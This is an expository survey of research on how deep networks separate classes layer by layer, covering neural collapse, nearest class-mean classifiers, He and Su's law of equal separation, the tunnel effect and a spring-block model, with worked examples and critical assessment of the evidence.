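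Most of this work used image classifiers and measured the classes they were trained to predict. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) shows that the results depend on which classes are measured. The study measured manifold capacity in BERT, a 12-layer language model trained to predict hidden words from their context. In one test, the classes were 80 frequent words, each with 50 occurrences in different sentences. Capacity rose with depth when the word was hidden, as the layers built up a prediction of it. When the word was visible, capacity was highest at the input and fell sharply in later layers. The input already identifies a visible word, and the layers then mix in information from the rest of the sentence, so occurrences of the same word become less alike. In four other language models, capacity for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, also rose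 with depth when words were hidden and fell when they were visible.

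## Class means and spread through depth, 2020 to 2023

Training usually continues after a network classifies every training picture correctly, because the loss is still above zero and more training can lower it by making the network's predictions more confident. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that the last layer's activations settle into a very regular pattern during this stage, which they call the terminal phase of training. They named the pattern neural collapse. By 2023, other researchers had looked for it in earlier layers, and two of them had proposed a simple law for how separation grows from layer to layer.

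### Neural collapse at the last layer

Four things happen together as training continues:

1. The within-class spread shrinks towards zero, so all pictures of a class end up near their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can have at once.
3. The weights that the final classifier uses for each class become proportional to the class mean.
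4. The network assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean.

For $C$ classes, the angle in the second point has the cosine

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

Two class means point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart. With 1,000 classes, the angle is barely more than 90°.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, combining three designs with seven image datasets and trying 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination. They kept the learning rate with the lowest test error for each and found the same trends across the 21 combinations. They also proved that if the final classifier is the best possible one for fixed activations, the third and fourth points follow from the first two, which concern the spread within classes and the positions of the class means.

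To track the spread, they used a ratio that takes direction into account. Let $\Sigma_W$ again be the within-class covariance matrix, and $\Sigma_B$ that of the class means around the overall mean:

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ sums a matrix's diagonal entries. $\Sigma_B$ usually has no inverse, because $C$ class means differ in at most $C-1$ directions. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{+}$ inverts it in those directions and ignores the rest. Papyan and colleagues divide $D$ by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the shape of a layer profile.

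With two equally large classes, the formula reduces to

$$D = \frac{4\,\sigma_d^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

where $d$ is the mean difference and $\sigma_d^2$ is the within-class variance along the line through the two class means. $D$ falls as the classes separate and, like the simpler ratio $R$, doesn't depend on the scale of a layer. In the example with three filters from the first section, it is 0.86 for layer A and 4 for layer B, so A again separates the animals better. Unlike $R$, $D$ is not affected by filters that have the same mean for cats and dogs.

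Test accuracy also rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations, measured from the first epoch without training errors to the last epoch. The median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, including two of the three ImageNet networks.

Collapse probably does not cause the improvement. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training images but reported that it did not appear on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) cites experiments by Mixon and colleagues in which collapse occurred even though the training labels were random. Collapse at the last layer therefore indicates little beyond a good fit to the training data.

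### Class means in earlier layers

In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) tracked the class means through an eight-layer network without convolutions, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer. At every layer, Papyan split the variation of the activations into variation between the class means and scatter around them. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrices measure how much the activations vary along particular directions.

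In the first layers, the eigenvalues of the class means were too small to stand out from the scatter. In later layers, one eigenvalue per class stood clearly above the rest, and these eigenvalues disappeared when Papyan removed the class means from the calculation. The largest came from the overall mean. The others became more similar in size with depth, so the centred class means came closer to being orthogonal.

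Papyan describes the class means as gaining energy with depth, where energy is their average squared length. This length depends on the scale of the layer, so growth of the means relative to the scatter is better evidence of separation.

### The nearest class mean as a classifier

The class means of any layer can also serve as a classifier. A researcher calculates them from the training pictures and assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean. For cats and dogs, this rule needs only the mean difference $d$ and the midpoint $m$ between the two class means. A picture with activation vector $h$ counts as a cat if

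$$d \cdot (h - m) > 0$$

The nearest-mean rule is a linear classifier, but unlike a linear probe it has no weights to train, and it is a stricter test of a layer. Suppose one filter outputs 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. A second filter's outputs are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs and a standard deviation of 3 for both. A probe can give the second filter zero weight and make no errors, but the nearest-mean rule adds the two outputs and gets about 37% of the pictures wrong.

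Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, applied the nearest class-center rule at several layers and measured the mismatch, the share of inputs on which the rule disagreed with the network's final answer. They conjectured that the mismatch never rises from one layer to the next, and that at each layer it falls during the terminal phase of training. They tested this with ResNets on five image datasets and with the language model BERT on four two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The mismatch was lower in deeper layers on both training and test data.

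The ResNets were measured at only six points, four of them at the ends of large groups of layers, so a temporary rise within a group would have gone unnoticed. The mismatch compares a layer with the network's answer instead of the correct label. On training pictures in the terminal phase, the network's answer and the correct label are practically the same. On test pictures, a layer can have a low mismatch because it makes the same errors as the whole network.

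Ben-Shaul and Dekel then added a term to the loss that pulls activations towards their class means, starting at a chosen layer. This lowered the mismatch in almost all layers. Final test accuracy rose from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, a collection with few labelled pictures, but only from 93.82% to 93.88% on Fashion-MNIST. They used test data to tune the term's strength and starting layer, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are.

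### Effective depth

Galanti and colleagues defined a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule's error on the training images is no higher than a small number $\epsilon$. For networks with layers of equal width, both with and without convolutions, they report that the effective depth stops growing once the network is deep enough. For example, if five layers are enough to separate the classes in a data set, a network of ten or twenty layers also separates them at about the fifth. Schilling and colleagues had similarly found in 2019 that the GDV at a given layer was about the same in networks of different depths.

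Galanti and colleagues found that the effective depth grew as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, and they used this to estimate test error. Suppose a network trained on half of the data mislabels a share $q$ of the other half. If we replace the second half's labels with the network's own answers, the network fits this partly wrong data set at its usual effective depth. We then measure how many layers it takes to fit the data when a share $p$ of the second half's labels is wrong. If this takes more layers than the network's effective depth, $q$ is probably smaller than $p$. The argument assumes that the network's errors are spread evenly over pictures and classes, which would not be true of a network that mostly confuses cats with dogs. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice.

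### Spread and angles at different depths

Parker and colleagues measured three of the four properties of neural collapse at every layer of a six-layer fully connected network with 4,096 units per layer, VGG11, and ResNet18. They trained the networks on five image datasets. The three properties developed at different depths.

The relative spread $D$ fell steadily over the earlier layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept approaching the pattern of neural collapse throughout the network. The mismatch of the nearest-mean rule also fell and levelled off, but later than $D$. It reached zero well before the last layer for MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100. Networks with other activation functions gave much the same results.

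Parker and colleagues measured how far the cosines between centred class means were from $-1/(C-1)$ on average, and they describe the change in the angles as increasing separation. Centred class means add up to zero, so if they are equally long, their cosines average exactly $-1/(C-1)$ at every layer, and the angles can't all widen. The measure then falls only when the angles become more alike, for example because the means of cats and dogs start close together and move apart.

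This can happen without any change in $D$. Suppose a layer has two filters and three classes with centred means (0, 0.2), (−0.87, −0.1) and (0.87, −0.1). The last two means are 167° apart, and the first is 97° from each. If the next layer multiplies the second filter's output by five, all three angles become 120°. The scatter in that filter also becomes five times as large, so $D$ stays the same. The nearest-mean rule can still improve because it treats all directions equally, which may be why its mismatch levelled off later.

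CIFAR-100 was an exception, because training did not clearly reduce the within-class spread in any of its networks, and the measurements were noisy. All results come from training images, and Parker and colleagues leave open whether they hold for new images.

### The law of equal separation

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used the same quantity $D$, which they call separation fuzziness, and found a more regular profile. If $D_0$ is the value for the raw input and $D_\ell$ the value after layer $\ell$, then

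$$D_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell} D_0$$

with a constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Every layer reduces $D$ by about the same factor, so the logarithm of $D$ falls along a straight line.

Their main example is a 20-layer network without convolutions, trained on Fashion-MNIST with Adam, a common training method. Its $\rho$ was 0.818, which means that each layer removed about 18% of the remaining $D$. The number of layers needed to halve $D$ is

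$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.818)} = \frac{0.693}{0.201} \approx 3.45$$

The last of the 20 layers is the classifier, so 19 layers contribute. By the law, $D$ and its inverse develop as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ as a share of $D_0$ | 100% | 37% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| $1/D$ as a multiple of $1/D_0$ | 1 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 20 | 45 |

When every layer reduces $D$ by the same factor, earlier layers reduce it by larger amounts. On an ordinary scale, the first five layers account for 63% of the original $D$ and the last four for less than 3%. If a researcher instead plots $1/D$, which rises as the classes separate, more than half of the gain occurs in the last four layers. On a logarithmic scale, all layers contribute equally. The same network can therefore appear to separate its classes early, late or steadily, depending only on how the researcher plots $D$.

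He and Su tested networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers and three training methods on Fashion-MNIST. The correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of $D$ was between −0.997 and −1 in all nine combinations. They found a similar linear relationship for CIFAR-10, for different learning rates, and for data in which half of the classes had five times as many images as the others. The relationship also appeared for each class separately, though with more noise.

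These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any steadily falling curve has a correlation close to −1. If each of the first ten layers in a 20-layer network lowered the logarithm of $D$ twice as much as each later layer, the correlation would still be −0.987. With three times as much, it would be −0.972. A four-layer network also provides only four points.

The experiments were also small. The standard network had 100 units per layer and was trained on 1,000 images, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. For each setting, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that followed the law best. The nine networks therefore show that training can produce equal steps, but not how often it does. The law also appeared with 2,000 and 5,000 images and with 32 × 32 pixels.

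### Two disagreements about depth

Parker and colleagues measured the same quantity, up to a constant factor, but their profiles levelled off in the later layers. They used much wider networks, far more training images and a different loss, and they did not select networks by the shape of the profile. Neither set of experiments shows which of these differences matters.

The law also fits poorly with a fixed effective depth. On Fashion-MNIST, the 8-layer networks of He and Su ended with a lower $D$ than the 20-layer networks. If both start from the same $D_0$, an 8-layer network must reduce $D$ more than 45-fold in seven layers. By its seventh layer, a 20-layer network has reduced it only about fourfold. Adding layers stretched the same process over the greater depth, whereas the results of Galanti and colleagues would suggest that the early part of the profile stays unchanged.

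Both findings can be correct if the nearest-mean rule reaches zero training error at a layer where $D$ is still fairly high. The error would then level off early, while $D$ would keep falling until the last layer.

He and Su used the law to look for the depth with the lowest final $D$, which they treated as the best. It was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, so harder datasets needed more layers. Layers with only 20 units were too narrow to separate the classes well, and networks with wide early layers and narrow later ones did better than the reverse.

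### How the steps become equal during training

Equal steps result from training. With random initial weights, $D$ may rise from the first layer to the last. In the early epochs, the lower layers learn to reduce $D$ faster than the upper ones. The upper layers catch up later, once the lower ones provide useful features.

In the 20-layer network, the line became visible at epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996. It then grew steeper as $\rho$ continued to fall. $D$ at the last layer did not settle until after epoch 400, and He and Su conclude that equal steps appear before neural collapse. The shape of a layer profile thus depends on when in training the researcher measures it. An early measurement overstates the lower layers' share of the separation in the finished network.

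The law can also hold for part of a network. He and Su kept the first ten layers of a trained network fixed and trained five new layers on top. The new layers reduced $D$ in equal steps, but the profile of $D$ across all 15 layers differed from that of a 15-layer network trained from scratch.

### Robustness and test accuracy

He and Su argue that equal steps make a network's separation less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Let $r_\ell = D_\ell / D_{\ell-1}$ be the factor for one layer. The factor for the whole network is the product

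$$T = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{L-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. If a disturbance adds the same small amount $\varepsilon$ to every factor, $T$ changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,T\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_{L-1}}\right)$$

For a given $T$, this sum is smallest when all the factors are equal. For example, two layers can reduce $D$ to a quarter with factors of 0.5 and 0.5, or with 0.25 and 1. Adding 0.01 to each factor raises their product from 0.25 to 0.2601 in the first case and to 0.2626 in the second.

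The result depends on the form of the disturbance. He and Su concede that the same $\varepsilon$ in every layer is unlikely. If the disturbance instead changes every factor by the same percentage, the total changes equally in both cases, and equal steps have no advantage. The argument is also about $D$ on the training data, so it does not directly cover errors on new or manipulated images.

They compared the test accuracy of two ways of training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Standard training updates all layers together. Frozen training updates the first ten layers while the last ten stay fixed, then updates the last ten while the first ten stay fixed.

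| | Standard training | Frozen training |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Training loss | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Correlation of $\log D$ with layer number | −0.997 | −0.971 |
| Test accuracy | 23.85% | 19.67% |

The network with more equal steps did better on new pictures, although both fitted the training pictures equally well. Both did badly, given that guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. They were trained on 1,000 single-channel pictures of 10 × 10 pixels. Frozen training also changes more than the equality of the steps. It makes the first ten layers adapt to random later layers that the second stage then changes, and this alone might harm test accuracy.

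He and Su note that some networks with good test performance do not follow the law. They report that further training can bring back the equal steps with about the same or better test accuracy. Later work looked more closely at networks that break the law.

### Where the law is weak or absent

The law depends on batch normalisation. Without it, networks were hard to train, and even the profiles of well-trained ones often weren't clearly straight. In residual networks, the steps were equal from block to block but not from layer to layer, and blocks with three layers reduced $D$ more than blocks with two. DenseNet161, a network with many extra connections between layers, also followed the law block by block. He and Su conclude that the block is the basic unit in such networks. But choosing the unit after seeing the profile makes it easier to find a straight line.

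The line was less clear in ResNet18 than in shallower residual networks. In VGG networks it was only approximate, and it improved when He and Su changed the filter size and the number of input channels. In simplified convolutional networks, it appeared only with the right balance of depth, filter size, number of channels and image size. He and Su suggest that $D$ may be the wrong measure for feature maps. On test images, even networks without convolutions followed the law only roughly.

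The pattern of equal steps failed completely for BERT. He and Su trained the model further to classify sentences as positive or negative, using 500 sentences of each kind. They tried summarising each sentence by the activations at its first position and by the average over all positions, but neither gave a straight line. They suspect that each layer of a language model learns features of single words or word parts instead of whole sentences. This doesn't contradict Ben-Shaul and Dekel, who found only that the nearest-mean mismatch falls with depth in BERT, not that it falls in equal steps.

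Where the law does hold, no single layer separates the classes on its own. He and Su therefore doubt that a few neurons in one layer can explain a prediction and recommend considering all layers together.

### A proof for deep linear networks

He and Su did not explain why training equalises the steps. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, proved a related result for networks whose layers only multiply their input by weights, with no rectifier or other nonlinear step. They replaced $D$ with the simpler ratio of the two spreads:

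$$D' = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)} = \frac{S_W}{S_B}$$

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The classes are equally large, and there are as many training examples as input dimensions. All examples have the same length and are orthogonal to each other, so two cats are no more alike than a cat and a dog.
- All layers except the last are as wide as the input, and this width is more than twice the number of classes.
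- The trained network outputs exactly the right label for every training example.
- The weights of neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning roughly that each layer stretches its output as strongly as the next layer stretches its input.
- In every layer except the last, all but $2C$ directions still have their starting scale, a small number $\varepsilon$.

Under these conditions, every layer before the last satisfies

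$$\frac{D'_{\ell+1}}{D'_{\ell}} \le 2\left(\sqrt{C}+1\right)\varepsilon^2$$

The last two assumptions hold if training takes infinitely small steps, starts from suitable orthogonal weights of scale $\varepsilon$ and finds a perfect solution. Yaras and colleagues showed that training then changes each weight matrix in at most $2C$ directions, through which the network learns to pass on the differences between classes. In all other directions, each layer multiplies the activations by $\varepsilon$, which reduces their variance by a factor of $\varepsilon^2$. Differences between examples of the same class therefore fade from layer to layer.

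The theorem gives an upper limit for each step, but one layer could still reduce $D'$ by far more than another. The limit is also very different from the rates in real networks. With five classes and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every layer must reduce $D'$ at least 1,500-fold, while the layers of the Fashion-MNIST network reduced $D$ by 18%.

Yaras and colleagues also ran experiments with five classes and ten examples per class, in networks with 6, 8 and 10 layers. The logarithm of $D'$ fell along nearly straight lines in both linear and rectifier networks. But the experiments started from $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is larger than the theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't explain the straight lines. At that value, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6, which would even allow $D'$ to rise. The rate of decline was also the same for all three network depths, whereas $\rho$ in the networks of He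 and Su depended on depth.

The choice of $D'$ also matters because $D'$ can fall in a linear network, where shrinking a direction that contains only scatter lowers the total scatter. He and Su point out that linear transformations leave $D$ roughly unchanged, because they alter the scatter and the class means in the same way. $D$ would therefore hardly fall from layer to layer in a linear network, and the nonlinear steps must be what lowers it. The proof thus describes one way depth can reduce spread, but it doesn't explain the original law.

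### Theory of collapse in other networks

Most proofs of neural collapse concern only the last layer. They treat its activations as numbers that training can set freely, and show that the best values have the collapsed pattern. Because these proofs leave out the input and all earlier layers, they can't predict how class separation changes from layer to layer.

In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) analyzed both the input data and the course of training, but only for a network with one hidden layer. They assumed that the cosine between two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and negative otherwise, that the starting weights are small and balanced, and that the data meet some further conditions. Training then aligns the activations of each class in a single direction, though their lengths can still differ. The directions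 of different classes become orthogonal, because rectified activations are never negative and so can't be more than 90 degrees apart. If the class means are equally long, subtracting the overall mean turns this arrangement into the equal angles of neural collapse.

The classes in this setting are already well separated at the input, so the proof does not cover networks that have to separate them over many layers. Min and colleagues note that earlier proofs of convergence to collapse used a squared-error loss and needed conditions such as a penalty on large weights, very wide layers or a starting point close to the solution. Their proof applies to the cross-entropy loss common in practice and needs none of these three conditions.

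For deeper networks, *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites the 2026 paper *Neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularized ResNets and Transformers*. Global optimality means that no other solution has a lower loss, including the penalty on large weights. Global optimality does not guarantee that training finds this solution, or that successive layers separate the classes in equal steps.

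## Early layers, late layers and the effect of training, 2023 to 2025

Under the law of equal separation (He and Su, 2023), every layer of a network contributes equally to separating the classes. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2023) reported that the later layers of many image classifiers add almost nothing to accuracy.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues trained fully connected networks, VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset. They then trained a linear probe on every layer. Probe accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and then hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it levelled off after about five layers in a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers, and after about eight in VGG-19. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

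To locate the boundary, they looked for the layer at which the probe reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Data | Layer at 95% | Layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

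The boundary is sharp in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 it moves by nine layers when the threshold rises from 95% to 98%. Accuracy in ResNet-34 is therefore still rising slowly in layers that count as part of the tunnel at 95%.

In VGG-19, the tunnel layers moved the activations for each class closer to their class mean and moved the class means apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions in which the activations vary noticeably, fell to about the number of classes. In the deeper layers, the rank collapsed within the first 75 training steps. The weights of the tunnel layers then changed much less than those of the extractor, but resetting them to their starting values badly damaged accuracy. The finished network therefore depends on its tunnel, even though a probe can classify the pictures without it. Shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full VGG-19,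 provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

Adding layers to the fully connected network only lengthened the tunnel, which always began at the fourth layer. This agrees with the fixed effective depth that Galanti and colleagues reported. The number of classes affected tunnel length more than the number of images did. ResNet-34 reached the 95% threshold at layer 9 when trained on three of the CINIC-10 classes and at layer 17 when trained on all ten. VGG-19 had equally long tunnels on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, although CINIC-10 is several times larger.

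A theorem in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a few layers can be enough. It assumes that each of two classes lies in its own flat subspace with $r$ dimensions, and that the two subspaces meet only at zero. A single layer with random weights that squares its outputs then makes the classes linearly separable with probability at least $1-\delta$, if its number of units is at least of the order of

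$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\,\log\frac{r}{\delta}$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. Suppose the cats lie on the horizontal axis at points $(t, 0)$ and the dogs on the vertical axis at $(0, t)$, with $t$ as often positive as negative. Both class means are zero and no straight line separates the animals. Squaring moves them to $(t^2, 0)$ and $(0, t^2)$, which a diagonal line separates. The random weights are needed when the subspaces don't line up with the axes. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so large pictures need no wider layer if their classes have few dimensions. Real classes fit the assumption only approximately, and the theorem does not predict how many layers a trained network will use.

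### Pictures unlike the training set

Compression makes a layer less useful for recognising other classes. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell through the tunnel together with the numerical rank. The tunnel layers keep little more than the differences between the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they lose much of the information that distinguishes other objects.

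In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the tunnel effect is. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or 100 ImageNet classes and fitted 8,604 probes, using eight unfamiliar datasets for each network. Their main measure is the share of the best layer's accuracy that remains at the second-to-last layer. For example, if the best layer reaches 60% on an unfamiliar dataset and the second-to-last reaches 45%, the network retains 75%. On average across the eight datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had a medium tunnel, 8 had a weak one, and 4 had practically none.

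Networks trained with random crops and mirror images retained 78% on average, compared with 64% without them. With the total fixed at 10,000 training pictures, spreading them over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding pictures per class had little effect. Higher resolution also helped, though less. A VGG-style network with 11 layers retained 89%, while one with 17 layers retained 69%. Eight widely used networks pretrained on all of ImageNet had no tunnel, apart from a weak one in two versions of ResNet-50. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training pictures and can take up the whole network.

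They also found that the two signs of a tunnel can appear at different depths. In a 17-layer network trained on small images, probe accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value only at layer 14, but accuracy on unfamiliar data had been falling since layer 9. Five layers therefore separated the training classes better while making the activations less useful for other classes.

The results conflict on whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the extractor from the first stage with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first task stayed at about 92%. When Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 64% to 38%. Swapping a tunnel that only passes on and compresses activations would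 not lower accuracy, so at least in the harder task the late layers had learned something about particular classes.

The depth of the plateau also depends on the temperature, a number that softmax can divide the class scores by before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more alike. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, compared normal training with training that starts from small class scores, which is equivalent to a high temperature. In a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, starting from small scores moved the first layer to reach 99% of the final probe accuracy from the end of the network to 68% of its depth. On unfamiliar data, the loss of accuracy between the best layer and the last rose from 16% to 51%.

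They explain this by how the network enlarges its class scores. It needs large scores to give confident answers at a high temperature, and it can reach them quickly if successive layers all amplify the same few directions. If ten layers each multiply one direction by 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first grows 58-fold and the second 2.6-fold. A few directions then dominate and the numerical rank falls. Neural collapse with 100 classes should leave 99 directions in the class scores, but the ResNet-34 with small initial scores had only 72. A ResNet-50 trained this way on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had 128, compared with 947 after normal training.

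### Three shapes of layer profile

Masarczyk and colleagues measured probe accuracy, while the law of equal separation concerns spread. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025) found that profiles of spread also vary in shape. They plotted $Q_\ell = \log D'_\ell$, where $D'$ is the simpler ratio of traces that Yaras and colleagues used in their proof. He and Su's $D$ includes only scatter in the directions that separate the class means, whereas $D'$ includes all scatter. For layer A in the example with three filters, $D$ is 0.86 and $D'$ is 2.59. Adding 97 filters with the same scatter but no difference between cats and dogs leaves $D$ at 0.86 and raises $D'$ to 86. Shi and colleagues got similar curves with both measures in networks with rectifiers, but in linear networks $D$ hardly reflected the changes from layer to layer.

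Their standard network had seven hidden layers of 100 units and learned from 2,560 MNIST pictures. They varied how nonlinear it was by changing what happens to negative activations. A rectifier sets them to zero, a linear network leaves them as they are, and the versions in between multiply them by 0.2 to 0.8. They also varied the randomness of training in four ways:

- They replaced a share of the labels with random ones and added noise to the pictures.
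- They raised the learning rate, which makes each training step larger.
- They used more dropout, which switches off random units during training.
- They used smaller batches, so that each step relied on fewer pictures.

All four had similar effects. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, $Q$ fell slowly at first and steeply near the output, so late layers did most of the separating. With more noise, the curve became straight, and every layer contributed equally. With weak nonlinearity and a lot of noise, $Q$ fell steeply at first and then flattened, so early layers did more. The law of equal separation therefore describes one of three shapes that the same network can produce, depending on how it is trained.

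### A chain of springs and blocks

Shi and colleagues compare the network to a row of $L$ blocks joined by springs. One end of the chain is fixed to a wall and someone pulls the other end to a distance $y$. Each spring stands for a layer, and its stretch for the amount by which that layer lowers $Q$. Friction under the blocks stands for nonlinearity, and random shaking stands for noise in training. Let $x_\ell$ be the position of block $\ell$, $v_\ell$ its velocity and $a_\ell$ its acceleration, and let $s_\ell = x_\ell - x_{\ell-1}$ be the stretch of the spring on its wall side. The block then moves according to

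$$a_\ell = k\,(s_{\ell+1} - s_\ell) - \gamma\,v_\ell + f_\ell + \varepsilon\,\xi_\ell$$

The first term on the right is the net pull of the two neighbouring springs, which have stiffness $k$. The second is damping, which slows the block in proportion to its speed. The third is friction, and the last is a random force of strength $\varepsilon$.

Without friction or noise, all the springs stretch equally. With friction but no noise, each block stops as soon as the net pull on it no longer exceeds the friction $\mu_\rightarrow$ against moving towards the pulled end. If the pull is strong enough to move every block, they come to rest at

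$$x_\ell^* = \frac{y\,\ell}{L+1} - \frac{\mu_\rightarrow}{k}\left(\frac{L\ell}{2} - \frac{\ell(\ell-1)}{2}\right)$$

Each spring is then longer than the one before it by $\mu_\rightarrow/k$. For example, with three blocks, a total distance of 12, and a stiffness and friction of 1, the four springs stretch by 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, whereas without friction they would stretch by 3 each. The lengths differ because friction on each block offsets part of the pull, so less of it reaches the springs near the wall. This corresponds to a network whose late layers do most of the class separation.

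Shaking frees the blocks, but it also pushes them backwards, where they meet a friction $\mu_\leftarrow$ that can have a different size. When the shaking is strong, the difference in stretch between neighbouring springs approaches

$$\frac{\mu_\rightarrow - \mu_\leftarrow}{2k}$$

If both frictions are 1, the springs are equal again. If the backward friction is 2, the difference is −0.5 and the springs stretch by 3.75, 3.25, 2.75 and 2.25, so those near the wall now stretch most. The model reproduces all three shapes only if the backward friction is the larger of the two. Shi and colleagues justify this by noting that noise builds up as activations pass through the network, so the deepest layers get the noisiest training signals.

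The chain is an analogy, and Shi and colleagues did not derive it from the equations of a network. They chose the friction and noise so that the blocks' motion would resemble the training curves. The model predicts that noise should bend the profile even in a linear network. They checked this in a linear network trained on random orthogonal data, and dropout or larger training steps did shift the separation towards the early layers.

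### Straight curves and test accuracy

For a given total stretch, a chain has the lowest elastic energy when its springs are equally stretched. In the example, the energy is 18 for equal springs and 20.5 for the unequal ones with friction. Shi and colleagues took this as a hint that networks with equal steps might also generalise best, and compared the curves' shapes with test accuracy. On MNIST, the straightest curves coincided with the highest accuracy for all four kinds of noise. In one comparison of learning rates (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01), the middle rate gave the straightest curve and an accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 91.9% and 90.0% for the others.

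Dropout during training also changed the shape of the curve of class separation across layers. In a convolutional network trained without dropout, the late layers did most of the separating. Adding 5% dropout straightened the curve and improved test accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% bent the curve the other way and made accuracy worse.

These experiments don't show that the straight curve causes the better accuracy. Moderate noise is a standard remedy for overfitting, and too much of it prevents a network from learning, so accuracy would peak at a medium noise level whatever the shape of the curve. The straight curve also doesn't always coincide with the best accuracy. When Shi and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the late layers of the best networks contributed slightly more to the separation than the early layers did. With larger training sets, the curves were more often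 wavy and fitted none of the three shapes.

### Equal steps with an early plateau

Equal steps in $D$ and an early plateau in probe accuracy can occur in the same network, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% while $D$ can keep falling. Suppose the activations of cats and dogs follow bell curves with the same scatter in every direction. The best linear classifier then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

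where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $D$ starts at 4 and every layer halves it, the result is:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

By the 95% rule, the tunnel begins at layer 4. Yet layers 5 to 8 reduce $D$ by a factor of 16, as much as layers 1 to 4 do. Probe accuracy would nearly stop rising halfway through the network, while $\log D$ would keep falling linearly to the last layer. The VGG-19 measurements are consistent with this, since the classes kept contracting and moving apart after probe accuracy had levelled off.

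The calculation doesn't settle the disagreement about deeper networks. If 16 layers achieved the same total reduction in equal steps, each would divide $D$ by 1.41, and accuracy would pass 95% at layer 7 instead of layer 4. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the boundary stayed at layer 4 however deep the network was. In some of Shi and colleagues' networks, the extra layers didn't help. One with 20 layers stopped improving $Q$ after about layer 13, and $Q$ got slightly worse between layers 14 and 18.

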